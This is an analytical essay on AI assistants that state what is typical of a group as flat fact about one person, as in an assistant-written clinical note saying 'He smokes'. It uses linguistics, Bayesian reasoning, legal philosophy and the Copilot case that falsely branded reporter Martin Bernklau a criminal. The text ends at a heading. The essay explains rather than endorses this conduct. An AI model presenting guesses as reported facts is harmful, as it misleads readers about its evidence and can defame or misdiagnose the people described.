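# AI assistants that state what is typical as if it had been reported

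## Sourced, inferred and typical claims

AI assistants built on large language models write a great deal of text about particular people. Doctors use them to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and businesses use them to summarise calls or keep a profile of each customer. The assistant starts from source material, which here means everything it has received about the case, such as a transcript, an image, a document or the user's own words. Where the source material has gaps, assistants often fill them with what is usually true of such cases, and they word the guess exactly as they would word something a person told them.

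Suppose that a man with a chronic lung disease sees his doctor, and that an assistant writes the note from a recording of the visit. Part of the note reads:

> He sleeps badly. He works nights. He smokes.

A patient told his doctor that he hardly sleeps, so that claim is sourced. He never mentioned his working hours, but he asked for an early appointment so that he could come straight from work, which suggests that he works nights. That claim is inferred. Nobody mentioned tobacco, but the assistant wrote that he smokes, which is a typical claim because most patients with his disease do.

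"He sleeps badly" is a sourced claim because the source material states it, verbatim or in paraphrase. "He works nights" is an inferred claim because details of this particular case support it, though the source material does not state it. "He smokes" is a typical claim because it is about this man but rests only on what is usual in similar cases. The base rate is the share of such patients who smoke. All three sentences are flat statements, which assert something without indicating how the writer came by it, so a doctor who reads the note later cannot tell which kind of claim each one is.

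Every inference draws on some general knowledge, so the line between inferred and typical claims needs a test. A claim is inferred if some detail in the source is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A man who works nights is much more likely to ask for that appointment than a man with the same disease who works days, so the claim that the patient works nights is inferred. The claim that he smokes is only typical, because nothing on the recording is more likely to come from a smoker with this disease than from a non-smoker with it. The result depends on the comparison group, since among adults in general the lung disease itself points to smoking. For this note the sensible group is patients with the disease, because the doctor already knows the diagnosis and what usually goes with it.

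Some claims fall between two categories. A patient who says "I haven't touched a drop since my daughter was born" has not quite said that he used to drink, but hardly anyone would talk that way otherwise, so "He used to drink" could count as a paraphrase or an inference. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a summary that says a patient has diabetes because he and his doctor discussed blood sugar. That claim falls between inferred and typical. The discussion is a detail of this case, but doctors raise blood sugar with many people who turn out to be healthy, and the weaker the detail, the more the claim relies on the base rate. If a patient says he takes "the usual dose" of a painkiller and the note gives a figure in milligrams, the claim falls between sourced and typical, because the patient did answer the question but the number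 comes entirely from what is usual.

### Neighbouring faults

A typical claim is often true, but its label depends on the evidence the assistant had. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), a study of what assistants write about their users, applies the same rule. A claim that goes beyond the evidence keeps its label even when it matches the person's real profile. Even if the man with the lung disease does smoke, "He smokes" is still a typical claim.

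This fault differs from hallucination as most researchers use the word. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. By that definition, "He smokes" would be a hallucination in the notes of non-smokers but no fault in the notes of smokers, although the assistant did the same thing in both. The research paper behind the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), mentions a common alternative definition, which is text grounded in neither the training data nor the user's prompt. This is broader, but it can also miss typical claims, because the model learned from its training data how many such patients smoke.

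A typical claim also doesn't have to contradict anything. Kalai and colleagues use the established term "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the prompt. If the patient had said that he never smoked, the note would contain an intrinsic hallucination, and anyone who compared it with the recording would find the conflict. But he didn't mention smoking, so someone who checks the note only for contradictions will leave the sentence in.

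Poor calibration is a different problem. An assistant is well calibrated when its claims turn out true as often as its wording suggests. Two assistants could each make unhedged statements that are true 95% of the time, one by working from recordings and mishearing a little, the other by ignoring the recordings and writing only what holds for 95% of patients with the diagnosis. Their calibration is identical, but a doctor would learn nothing about the patient from the second assistant's notes that she could not have found in a textbook, and every line would falsely imply that it came from the recordings.

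### Evidential marks and confidence marks

A writer can show where a claim comes from with an evidential mark, which may be a word, a word ending or a label. Examples are "the patient said" for a sourced claim, "judging by the appointment he asked for" for an inferred one, and "as is usual with this disease" for a typical one. A confidence mark, such as "probably" or "80%", shows how sure the writer is, wherever the claim comes from.

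Linguists have studied the difference for decades, because many languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers of how the speaker knows something. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, says more than a quarter of the world's languages have them. Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, has five. One covers what the speaker saw, and another what the speaker heard, smelt, tasted or felt. The other three come close to sourced, inferred and typical claims. Speakers use the "reported" form for what someone else told them, the "inferred" form for what they conclude from visible traces, and the "assumed" form for what they conclude from reasoning or common sense when there are no traces. As Aikhenvald explained in an earlier book, even a sentence like "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix for its source in Tariana. English speakers can add "they say" or "I hear that"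 or leave it out, so an assistant that writes "He smokes" in English breaks no rule of grammar.

Aikhenvald also holds that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability, and she points out that speakers can lie by choosing the wrong evidential. A Tariana speaker who used the reported form for "he smokes" when nobody had told her so would mislead her listener even if the man smoked. English clinical notes have no such suffix, but readers generally expect a line in the history to come from the patient or his records, so a typical claim written there can mislead them in much the same way, even if it happens to be true.

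Confidence marks cannot replace evidential ones. De Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, gives the example of John, whose light is on. From that one piece of evidence a speaker may say "John is at home", "John must be at home" or "John may be at home", depending on how confident the speaker is. The same degree of confidence can also rest on different evidence. "He probably smokes" might come from a packet of cigarettes in the man's coat, a remark by his wife or the base rate, and a doctor would want to know which. If it came from the wife, the doctor can ask her what she meant. If it came from the base rate, the doctor can only ask the patient, and she needs to know that no one has done so yet.

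A sourced claim can also be less certain than a typical one. Many doctors would doubt the sourced claim "The patient said that he takes his tablets every day". If a man's note says "He has two kidneys" but nobody has examined his kidneys, the claim is typical and almost certainly true.

In practice the two sorts of mark overlap. De Haan notes that the Dutch sentence *Het moet een goede film zijn* can mean either that the film must be good or that people say it is. According to *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), English phrases that name a source can strengthen or weaken a statement. Some linguists reject the separation altogether. Matthewson (2020) defends the view that all evidentials carry some meaning of the kind expressed by "must" and "may", and that all words of that kind carry some evidential meaning. On either view, the doctor still cannot tell from "probably" whether the patient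 said anything.

### Counting the base rate twice

Some figures show what the missing mark can do to a reader. Suppose that 80% of patients with the lung disease smoke and that the doctor knows it. Before she opens the note, she gives this patient an 80% chance of smoking. Then she reads "He smokes". She takes the sentence for a report, and she assumes that such reports are right 95% of the time in either direction: 95% of smokers appear in their notes as smokers, and 5% of non-smokers do so by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

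(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.76 / 0.77 ≈ 98.7%

Her arithmetic is correct, but she has learned nothing. The assistant would have written "He smokes" about any patient with this disease whose recording didn't mention smoking, whether or not he smoked, so the sentence should leave her estimate at 80%. She counted the base rate twice, first as her own starting point and then as a report.

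Adding a confidence level does not fix this. Suppose the assistant writes "80% likely to smoke", and the figure is perfectly calibrated. If the doctor thinks the figure comes from the recording and treats it as a source that is right 80% of the time, she combines it with her own 80% estimate and arrives at 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If the assistant had instead written "Most patients with this disease smoke; nobody asked him", her estimate would have stayed at 80%.

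Forensic scientists call this error the double-counting fallacy. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, describe a fingerprint analyst whose own comparison narrowly favours a match with the suspect. A colleague then mentions that the DNA on the weapon does not match. Because DNA analysis is generally more reliable, the analyst defers to it and reports "no match". The court now has two results that agree, and it acquits a guilty man. Had the analyst reported the match, the conflict between the results might have led the court to ask for more evidence. Gebharter and Sikorski accept that outside information can make an expert right more often while making the expert's report less useful to the person who has to decide. Similarly, the assistant's guess is right four times out of five, but it leaves the doctor worse informed than a blank line would.

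Forensic scientists are advised to keep such information out of their reports. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, says in its statement of views *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that a fingerprint examiner should draw conclusions from fingerprints and leave the suspect's confession or criminal record to police, prosecutors and jurors. The commission's formal test is whether information helps the examiner judge how probable the physical evidence would be if the proposition were true, or if it were false. The base rate of smoking fails an equivalent test because it does not help predict what a smoker or a non-smoker with this disease would have said during the visit. Gebharter and Sikorski support the principle but argue that the purely probabilistic version of the test allows some double counting, depending on how the facts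 of a case cause one another.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists made the doctor's mistake. They treated their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent, which is the assumption behind the 98.7%. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which works in the opposite direction. The 98.7% therefore applies to a reader who fully trusts the note and overstates the effect on a sceptical one.

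### Where the errors fall

Among 1,000 patients with the disease who did not mention smoking, about 800 smoke and 200 do not. If the assistant writes "He smokes" in every note, it is wrong about all 200 non-smokers. A doctor who is 98.7% confident in each note expects about 13 errors.

A real source that is right 95% of the time for both smokers and non-smokers would get 40 smokers and 10 non-smokers wrong, and every patient would run the same 5% risk of a false note. The assistant gets every non-smoker wrong and every smoker right. Even if 95% of these patients smoked, so that the assistant made only 50 errors, as few as the real source, all 50 would still be about non-smokers. An assistant that wrote "smokes" for a random 80% of patients and "does not smoke" for the others would do worse overall, with 320 errors. It would be wrong about 80% of the non-smokers and 20% of the smokers.

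These errors often affect the patients for whom the detail matters most. When a non-smoker has a disease that mostly affects smokers, a doctor has reason to look for another cause, such as dust at work or an inherited condition. A false statement that the patient has smoked removes that reason, and nobody is likely to question it because it looks ordinary.

### How models learn to continue text

Language models acquire this habit in pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust it until it predicts each next word well. The statements in that text are not labeled true or false, as OpenAI explains, so the model learns only which continuations are likely. It writes by producing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating.

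In a lung patient's note, "smoker" is a likely continuation after "smoking status". It may be likely because the patient has just said so or because notes about such patients usually contain it, and both reasons raise the same probability. Doctors write "smokes" without qualification because they have asked, and a model can learn that wording from thousands of finished notes without access to the conversations behind them. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* predicts that probability will influence models even in tasks where it should play no part, such as reversing a list. Recording what a patient said is another such task.

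Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining leads to errors on facts without repeated support in the training data, such as a stranger's birthday, but not on recurring regularities such as grammar. Whether a particular patient smokes is also a one-off fact, but a strong regularity makes it easier to guess. A model that guesses "smokes" is usually right, while a guessed birthday is nearly always wrong, so developers are less likely to notice that the model guessed about smoking.

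Later stages of training are supposed to correct such habits, but Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give full credit for a correct answer and none for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the best policy. They propose telling the model how much credit it will get for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. That rule would stop the model from guessing birthdays, but not from saying "He smokes" when that is 80% likely to be true, unless developers set the threshold higher or decided that a base rate, however high, does not justify a flat statement about one patient.

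## Why a high probability does not license a flat statement

Many philosophers deny that a high probability is enough to justify an assertion, and a few also deny that a group's rate always gives the probability for one of its members. If 95% of patients with a disease smoke, the argument for writing "He smokes" in one patient's note needs both claims. It assumes that this patient is 95% likely to smoke and that a writer may assert anything that probable. Philosophers have debated this kind of reasoning for about fifty years, mostly using lotteries and lawsuits as examples.

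### Lottery tickets and newspapers

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) imagines a lottery in which Bert has bought five of the hundred tickets. Alfred knows this and nothing else that bears on the draw, so he should think it 95% probable that Bert will lose. If Bert does lose, Alfred was right, but he did not know in advance that Bert would lose. Selling more tickets to other people could raise the probability to any level short of 100%, and Alfred still would not know.

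In Thomson's example, Alfred then tells Bert that he knows Bert will lose and that there is no point in keeping his tickets. Following this advice is risky, because a winner without a ticket must wait six months for the prize. If Bert throws the tickets away and later learns that Alfred was relying only on the number of tickets sold, he has a right to complain, and Thomson holds that he has as much right if he lost as if he won. Bert already knew the odds, so he took Alfred to have inside information, perhaps that someone had rigged the draw. A doctor who already knows the base rate and reads "He smokes" could make the same complaint, even if the patient does smoke.

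DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, finds that the same limit applies to plain statements as well as to strong claims like Alfred's "I know". Someone with one of 20 million lottery tickets can say "It's probably a loser", but not "It's a loser". Someone who has read in the morning paper that the Bulls beat the Knicks can simply say that the Bulls won, although a misprinted score is more likely than a winning ticket. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two people with the same chance of having won a lottery. One has a one-in-a-million ticket and no news of the draw. The other had a one-in-a-thousand ticket and has looked for its numbers in the paper without finding them, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it won, allowing for misprints. Most people would say that only the newspaper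 reader knows the ticket lost. Since the probabilities are the same, something other than probability must justify the flat statement.

DeRose gives two cases against the view that we can't flatly call a lottery ticket a loser because some ticket has to win, so anyone who said this of every ticket would be wrong once. In the first, a billionaire hands out a million numbered tickets and draws from 100 million numbers. There is a 99% chance that nobody wins, yet no ticket holder can flatly say "I lost". In the second, a newspaper adopts a printing method that cuts errors overall but guarantees that one copy in each edition of over a million will report every score the wrong way round. Its readers would still say that the Bulls won.

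### Gatecrashers and buses

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501. A civil claim needs only to be more likely true than false, so the organisers should apparently win their case against him. By the same reasoning, they should win against every other spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though they agree that 499 people had already paid.

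Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, thinks this puzzle rests on a mistake about lawsuits. The organisers would have to prove a particular unlawful entry, and the chance that this spectator made any given one of the 501 is 1 in 1,000. He compares the spectator to a man who admits in a bar to one of ten recent burglaries but will not tell the police which, and whom no court could convict on that admission. Schauer grants that his solution does not apply to the bus case, where there is only one accident and everyone agrees which it was.

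In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She could not identify the bus, so she sued the only company that ran a line on that street. Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that the courts rejected her claim, although most of the buses there belonged to the company. Enoch and colleagues compare two versions of such a case. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's testimony but typically refuse to rely on the market share.

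In 1992, Gary Wells asked members of the public and trial judges to decide cases in which a bus company was blamed for an accident. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* reports that most would find against the company on the word of a witness who is right 90% of the time, or of an expert whose method of matching tyre tracks is right 90% of the time. They would not do so just because the company runs 90% of the traffic on the route, or because tracks from the scene matched nine of its ten buses and only one of its rival's ten. The last result is odd, because the tracks are evidence about this particular accident.

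### What a witness adds

For Thomson the difference is causal. In her version, six in ten cabs are red and the rest are green. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain her testimony, but the share of red cabs in town would have been the same whichever cab caused the accident. Evidence can also help explain the event itself, as a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers earlier that evening would help explain why one of them ran somebody off the road. Even statistics can have a causal connection to the particular case. When a firm's workforce looks very different from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

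Thomson argues that without such a connection, a jury that gets the verdict right is merely lucky. She imagines two men who independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell who fired it. A jury that convicted the man with 95 pellets of murder would have good reason to think him guilty, but it would be in Alfred's position. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck replied that he found her main argument unconvincing, though he was far from sure that she was wrong.

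Instead of appealing to causes, Enoch and colleagues test whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have said that it was a Blue Bus, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. The market share would still have been 70%, so a court that relied on it would have reached the same verdict. Likewise, if the ticket had won, the newspaper reader would have learned of the win, while the person who knew only the odds would still have believed that the ticket had lost.

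Smith gives counterexamples to the sensitivity test in both directions. In the first, the witness saw a Blue Bus but has a grudge against the company and would have named it whatever she saw. Her testimony is not sensitive, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge may still rely on it. In the second, Joe is one of 100 people who carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of the 100 paid. If Joe is a thief who took a set on impulse, then had he not stolen it he would have left with nothing, and the evidence against him would not exist. That evidence is sensitive, but it would still be wrong to convict him on it. Enoch and colleagues have a partial answer to the first case, which is that a bad witness can fail the test but statistical evidence fails it even when it is good. Joe's case is harder for them because the statistical evidence passes. The tyre-track evidence that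 Wells's judges rejected also passes, since a bus from the rival company would probably have left different tracks.

Smith asks instead which mistakes would need explaining. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied, hallucinated, or saw another firm's bus painted with Blue Bus's logo. If the company owns 90% of the buses and this one belonged to somebody else, that could just so happen. Smith calls the support that testimony gives "normic". Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He proposes that courts require this support for a verdict, and they could also require a threshold of probability. He applies the idea outside court too. Someone who told Joe's family and employer that he was a thief, based only on the 99 in 100 figure, would do him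 an injustice, though it might be fair to believe that Joe is very likely a thief.

Timothy Williamson's theory of assertion fits these judgements. In *Knowing and asserting*, he treats assertion like a move in a game and holds that its rule is to assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* compares breaking this rule to giving an order without the authority to give it. When a speaker whose assertion is challenged falls back on "probably", listeners hear a retreat to a weaker claim. The rule explains why nobody may say "It's a loser" on the odds alone, provided that the odds do not give knowledge. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, denies that knowledge is the norm of assertion. DeRose's milder working assumption, that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they flatly assert, is enough for the present question.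 On that assumption, a note that says "He smokes" on the odds alone would mislead its reader about the writer's evidence.

How much evidence a writer needs to state something flatly may also depend on what the reader stands to lose. Thomson allows a person who put cold chicken in the icebox that morning to say that there is some there. But if a mistake would have terrible consequences, she should get up and look.

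### The case for statistics

Some theorists doubt that individual evidence differs from statistical evidence. One person calling another "sweetie" seems to be evidence about those two people in particular, but it is evidence that they are a couple only because usually only couples talk that way. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, discuss this example and quote an earlier book by Schauer, who called what looks like individual analysis "an aggregate of stereotypes". Ross points out that one could estimate a witness's chance of error from the record of similar witnesses, and complains that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical. Thomson can accept nearly all of this. Her confidence that a red cab made the witness say "red" may rest on statistics about witnesses, but the testimony still depends on the colour of the cab in this accident,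 whereas the proportion of red cabs in town does not.

Courts are also less consistent than the bus case suggests. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* describes lawsuits over harmful substances in which judges regularly accept purely statistical evidence. DNA is the best-known exception. Police sometimes run a crime scene sample through a database and match it to someone they had no other reason to suspect, and courts have convicted people on little more than that. Enoch and colleagues think their test allows these convictions, because the defendant's DNA would most likely not have been at the scene if he had not committed the crime. Smith's standard would block them, since a stranger can share the profile by chance. He admits that this could be a reason to reject his standard.

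The main argument for statistics is accuracy, which Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, calls perhaps the most obvious purpose of a trial. If 900 of 1,000 spectators did not pay, a court makes 100 mistakes if it finds against all of them and 900 if it finds against none. Enoch and colleagues concede that a parent choosing a legal system for her children would prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people to one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. They defend the law's caution on the basis of incentives, because a man who knows that the court will convict him because 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers has no reason to buy a ticket. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also expresses doubt that theories of knowledge neatly imply that statistics can never suffice for legal responsibility.

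*Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* disputes the assumption that excluding statistical evidence must make verdicts less accurate. A threshold sets only the minimum probability needed to convict. Suppose the number rolled on a ten-sided die gives the chance of guilt in tenths, and a court convicts whenever that chance is above 80%. The court convicts on nine and ten, and if those come up equally often, 95% of its convictions are correct. Two kinds of evidence can therefore meet the same threshold but produce different numbers of wrongful convictions, depending on how far above it the cases tend to be.

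The accuracy argument does not apply to notes, whoever is right about trials. A court has to find for or against the organisers and will make mistakes either way, but the writer of a note can give the rate and add that nobody asked the patient. The statement "Most of the crowd didn't pay, and nobody saw whether he did" would be true of every one of the 1,000 spectators.

### From a group to one person

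The other premise of the original argument was that if 95% of such patients smoke, this patient is 95% likely to smoke. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, deny that this kind of inference is generally safe. They discuss a real Minneapolis prosecution of two brothers of Hmong descent. Police data showed that 95% of the city's smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. On the usual arithmetic, the brothers' ancestry multiplies the odds of guilt by 95/6, or about 16. If the other evidence, a package of drugs sent to their address, made guilt 50% likely, their ancestry would raise that to more than 90%.

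Di Bello and colleagues reply that the 95% describes smuggling in general, but the brothers were accused of one particular crime. Crimes of the same type differ in place, time and method, so the people who commit them differ too. A daytime burglary in a rich district by someone skilled at picking locks may have a very different set of likely culprits from burglaries as a whole. Nobody knows the figure for this crime, so nobody can say how much weight, if any, a jury should give the profile. Di Bello and colleagues see less of a problem when a judge decides whether a defendant is likely to commit another offence, because that question is itself general.

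By this reasoning, the premise is safest for lasting traits. The smoking rate among patients is fairly direct evidence about whether a given patient smokes. It is much weaker evidence about whether he smoked on the way to this appointment, since people may behave differently when they are about to see a doctor.

A rate holds only for the people it describes. Jessie Munton, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), argues that a person can believe a correct statistic and still be wrong about where it applies. Someone who learns what is true of a group in one town and expects the same of its members everywhere has made this error, and checking the original figure would not reveal it.

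Other philosophers consider what the writer owes to the person described. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that when we form beliefs about people, we should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception, and that while that remains possible, we do not know that the generalisation holds for him. In a 2020 paper on racial generalisations, Renée Bolinger gives the example of someone who takes a Salvadoran man at a school for a janitor because most of the Salvadorans there are janitors. She holds that the more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence we need before we treat something as true, and that inferences of this kind expose the same people to mistakes again and again.

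Enoch and colleagues reject a related complaint, that convicting on statistics punishes people for belonging to a group. They say a court punishes the defendant for the crime, whatever evidence it uses, and that defendants are entitled to accurate procedures. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* reports Schauer's broader defence of generalising, which he considers sometimes both appropriate and just. The article also covers laws against pit bulls, which made up 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. A town could ban the breed on those figures without asserting that any particular dog had bitten anyone. Schauer's view supports some policies based on rates, but it does not settle what one may flatly say about an individual.

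### Testing sentences from one note

"He works nights", which the writer inferred from the patient's request for an early appointment, clearly passes the sensitivity test. If the patient worked days, he most probably would not have made that request, and the writer would have had no reason to mention nights.

"He smokes" is more complicated than a lottery ticket because smoking can cause lung disease. If this man had never smoked, he might not have fallen ill, and nobody would have written the note. On that reading the claim is sensitive, much as the evidence against Joe was, and Thomson could even call the disease individual evidence of smoking. But the claim is not sensitive among patients who have the disease. It is in the present tense, so it would also be false if he had quit five years ago. He would still have the disease and would still have said nothing about tobacco, and "he smokes"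 would still be in the note. The same is true of a non-smoker who fell ill from dust at work.

"Most patients with this disease smoke; nobody asked him" passes every test. If most of them did not smoke, competent surveys would probably have found that out, and an error in the surveys would need an explanation. The surveys also have the causal connection that Thomson asks for, because their results depend on what patients do. A writer can know the rate from the surveys and know from the recording that nobody asked, as Williamson's rule requires. The sentence leaves open that the man is an exception, as Moss wants, and it does not treat him as a smoker, so Bolinger's higher standard for doing that does not apply. Schauer would have no reason to object either.

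Most of these views would also allow "He probably smokes", just as DeRose allows "It's probably a loser". That wording admits the risk of error, but it would not have satisfied Bert, who wanted to know whether Alfred had any evidence besides the odds. Munton's problem remains even with the full sentence. If the surveys covered hospital inpatients thirty years ago, "most patients with this disease smoke" may be true of those inpatients but a poor guide to a man who walked into a clinic this week.

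## The court reporter described as a criminal

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent decades covering trials at the Tübingen district court. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to see how it presented his articles. Copilot described him as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered.

The public broadcaster SWR reported the case, and alugha, a video translation company, published an English transcript of the programme. In one answer, Copilot described a "54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau from Tübingen" who faced charges of abusing children. In another, it described him as a 37-year-old drug addict, an escapee and a hostage-taker. It also gave his address and telephone number, with directions. When he asked whether he really was a convicted father, Copilot answered yes and called it unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family.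 *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, published by heise online, quotes a version in which he had confessed in court and felt ashamed.

According to heise online, these were all defendants in trials that Bernklau had covered, which would explain the two ages. German newspapers usually don't name defendants, so an article may give a man's age, home district and confession but no full name except the reporter's. If Copilot drew on such articles, it put the reporter's name where a defendant's name would normally appear.

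### Three days of quiet

Bernklau turned to the data protection authorities, and the Bavarian office contacted Microsoft. The accusations disappeared but came back after three days. Bernklau later told The Register that Copilot now seemed to block his name completely, though its behaviour had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024). Blocking his name also hides everything true about him, including his journalism.

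Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken action. It also said that it tells users they are dealing with an AI system and advises them to check the links. When SWR asked for comment, the company pointed to its terms of use. Jessica Heesen, an AI expert on the programme, said those terms exclude liability for Copilot's answers and describe the service as entertainment.

Public prosecutors twice declined to bring charges because, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, no real person had made the accusations. Bernklau's lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand. In May 2026, Ibrahim wrote only that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had "initially failed" (*AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*).

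Copilot's answers improved. When The Decoder asked who Bernklau was, Copilot replied, drawing on SWR's report, that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, attributes a similar reply in September 2024 to an automatic response Microsoft built for questions about the case.

### Misread pages or a learned association

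Nobody has established why Copilot described Bernklau as a criminal. Copilot combines a language model with results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so the mistake could have arisen in two ways. Copilot may have found Bernklau's court reports through Bing and confused him with the accused. Or the language model may have learned in training to associate his name with words about abuse and fraud.

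Some evidence suggests that the error came from misread pages. As a test, Bernklau entered the name of a judge he knew who heard criminal cases. Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator of sexual abuse for which he had convicted a psychotherapist a few weeks earlier. Developers usually collect training text months before they release a model, so Copilot probably found that case through search. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023) describes a similar mix-up alleged in a lawsuit that year. A businessman named Jeffrey Battle said that Bing's AI summaries attributed Jeffrey Leon Battle's conviction for seditious conspiracy to him.

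Thorne argues that the learned association is the cause: Bernklau's articles were in the training data, so the most probable words to accompany his name concern crime. But Thorne infers this from how language models work, and says only that the articles were "presumably" in the data. The Register's reporter offers some indirect support. When he asked Copilot for articles he had written, it listed made-up headlines on topics he had covered. The same query later returned real articles with links. Copilot could evidently write about a person without properly using search results, and it made up headlines typical of such a journalist instead.

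Copilot's citations do not settle the matter either. Its accurate answer to The Decoder linked to videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem.

If Copilot had retrieved the reporter's articles, it misread sources that showed who wrote them. If it relied on an association learned in training, it stated what is typical of the wrong group. Few court reporters commit the crimes they cover, but a name that keeps appearing beside the details of a crime often belongs to the accused. Both may have happened, since a model also uses patterns learned in training to interpret the articles it retrieves.

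### When a common pattern hides a rare one

Experiments show that such an association could produce false accusations even if every article in the training data were accurate. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Yuji Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on true statements can merge them into false ones. This effect, which they call knowledge overshadowing, happens when a question contains two conditions and the model responds as if only the more familiar one were there.

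Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), measures it by training a model on two groups of statements. The statements share most of their wording, but one detail differs between the groups and determines the correct continuation. The model sees one group more often than the other. The researchers then give it the shared wording with the rarer detail and count how often it produces the continuation that belongs to the more common detail.

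The error rate rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities: how many times more often the dominant pattern appears in training, the length of the shared wording relative to the detail that distinguishes the groups, and the size of the model. If the dominant pattern goes from twice as common as the rare one to 20 times as common, errors therefore increase by about as much as if it went from five times to 50 times. Larger models make more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as generalising too far from the dominant pattern, and a model that is better at generalising may overgeneralise more readily.

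A trial report resembles this set-up. Nearly all of its wording would be the same whether the man it names was the defendant or the reporter, and the only sign of which he was may be the word "by" before his name. The resemblance makes the learned association plausible, but it cannot show what happened inside Copilot.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method masks parts of the prompt and checks whether the model's predictions change. If masking a word barely changes them, the model is probably giving that word too little weight. The method then raises the probability of continuations that are more likely with the word than without it. This improved results by 27.9% on the researchers' own test and by 13.1% on MemoTrap, where the model must complete familiar sayings with unexpected endings. On NQ-Swap, where a passage gives a different answer from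 the one the model is likely to have learned in training, the gain was 18.3%.

NQ-Swap resembles the clinical notes problem because the model has to report what the passage says even when something else is more usual. But the method can only strengthen a detail that is in the prompt. Bernklau entered a name and a town, so unless the search also supplied a page that identified him as a reporter, there was no such detail to strengthen.

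### Appearing together without being related

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Xiao Zhang, Miao Li and Ji Wu, 2024) examines what models learn from further training on text containing new facts. A model trained on the sentence "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" may learn the relation between the city and the country, or merely that "Ottawa" is likely to appear near "Canada". Either helps it predict the next word, so good predictions do not prove that it has learned the relation.

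The difference appears when someone uses the fact in a new way. A model that has learned only the co-occurrence can answer "What is the capital of Canada?", but the same association would make "Ottawa" a likely continuation of "The capital of Canada is not". Zhang, Li and Wu found that models tend to learn co-occurrence first, which is enough for simple questions but transfers poorly to questions that need several steps of reasoning. They found co-occurrence knowledge mainly in the middle layers of the network and knowledge of the actual relation in the lower layers.

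Two methods improved the model's learning of relations. One trained it on text that implies a fact without putting the two names side by side, so that co-occurrence alone would not help. The other made it forget the co-occurrence statistics it had picked up, which made the relation easier to learn from ordinary text.

For a court reporter, the two kinds of knowledge lead to opposite descriptions. "Bernklau reported on the abuse trial" and "Bernklau was the defendant in the abuse trial" both put his name near the same crime. A model that has kept only this co-occurrence has to fill in the relation, and a man named alongside an abuse charge is usually the defendant.

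These experiments used open models much smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, which can also search the web. But searching does not remove the problem, as a Munich court found in 2026 when it compared an AI-written answer with its sources.

### Who answers for the statement

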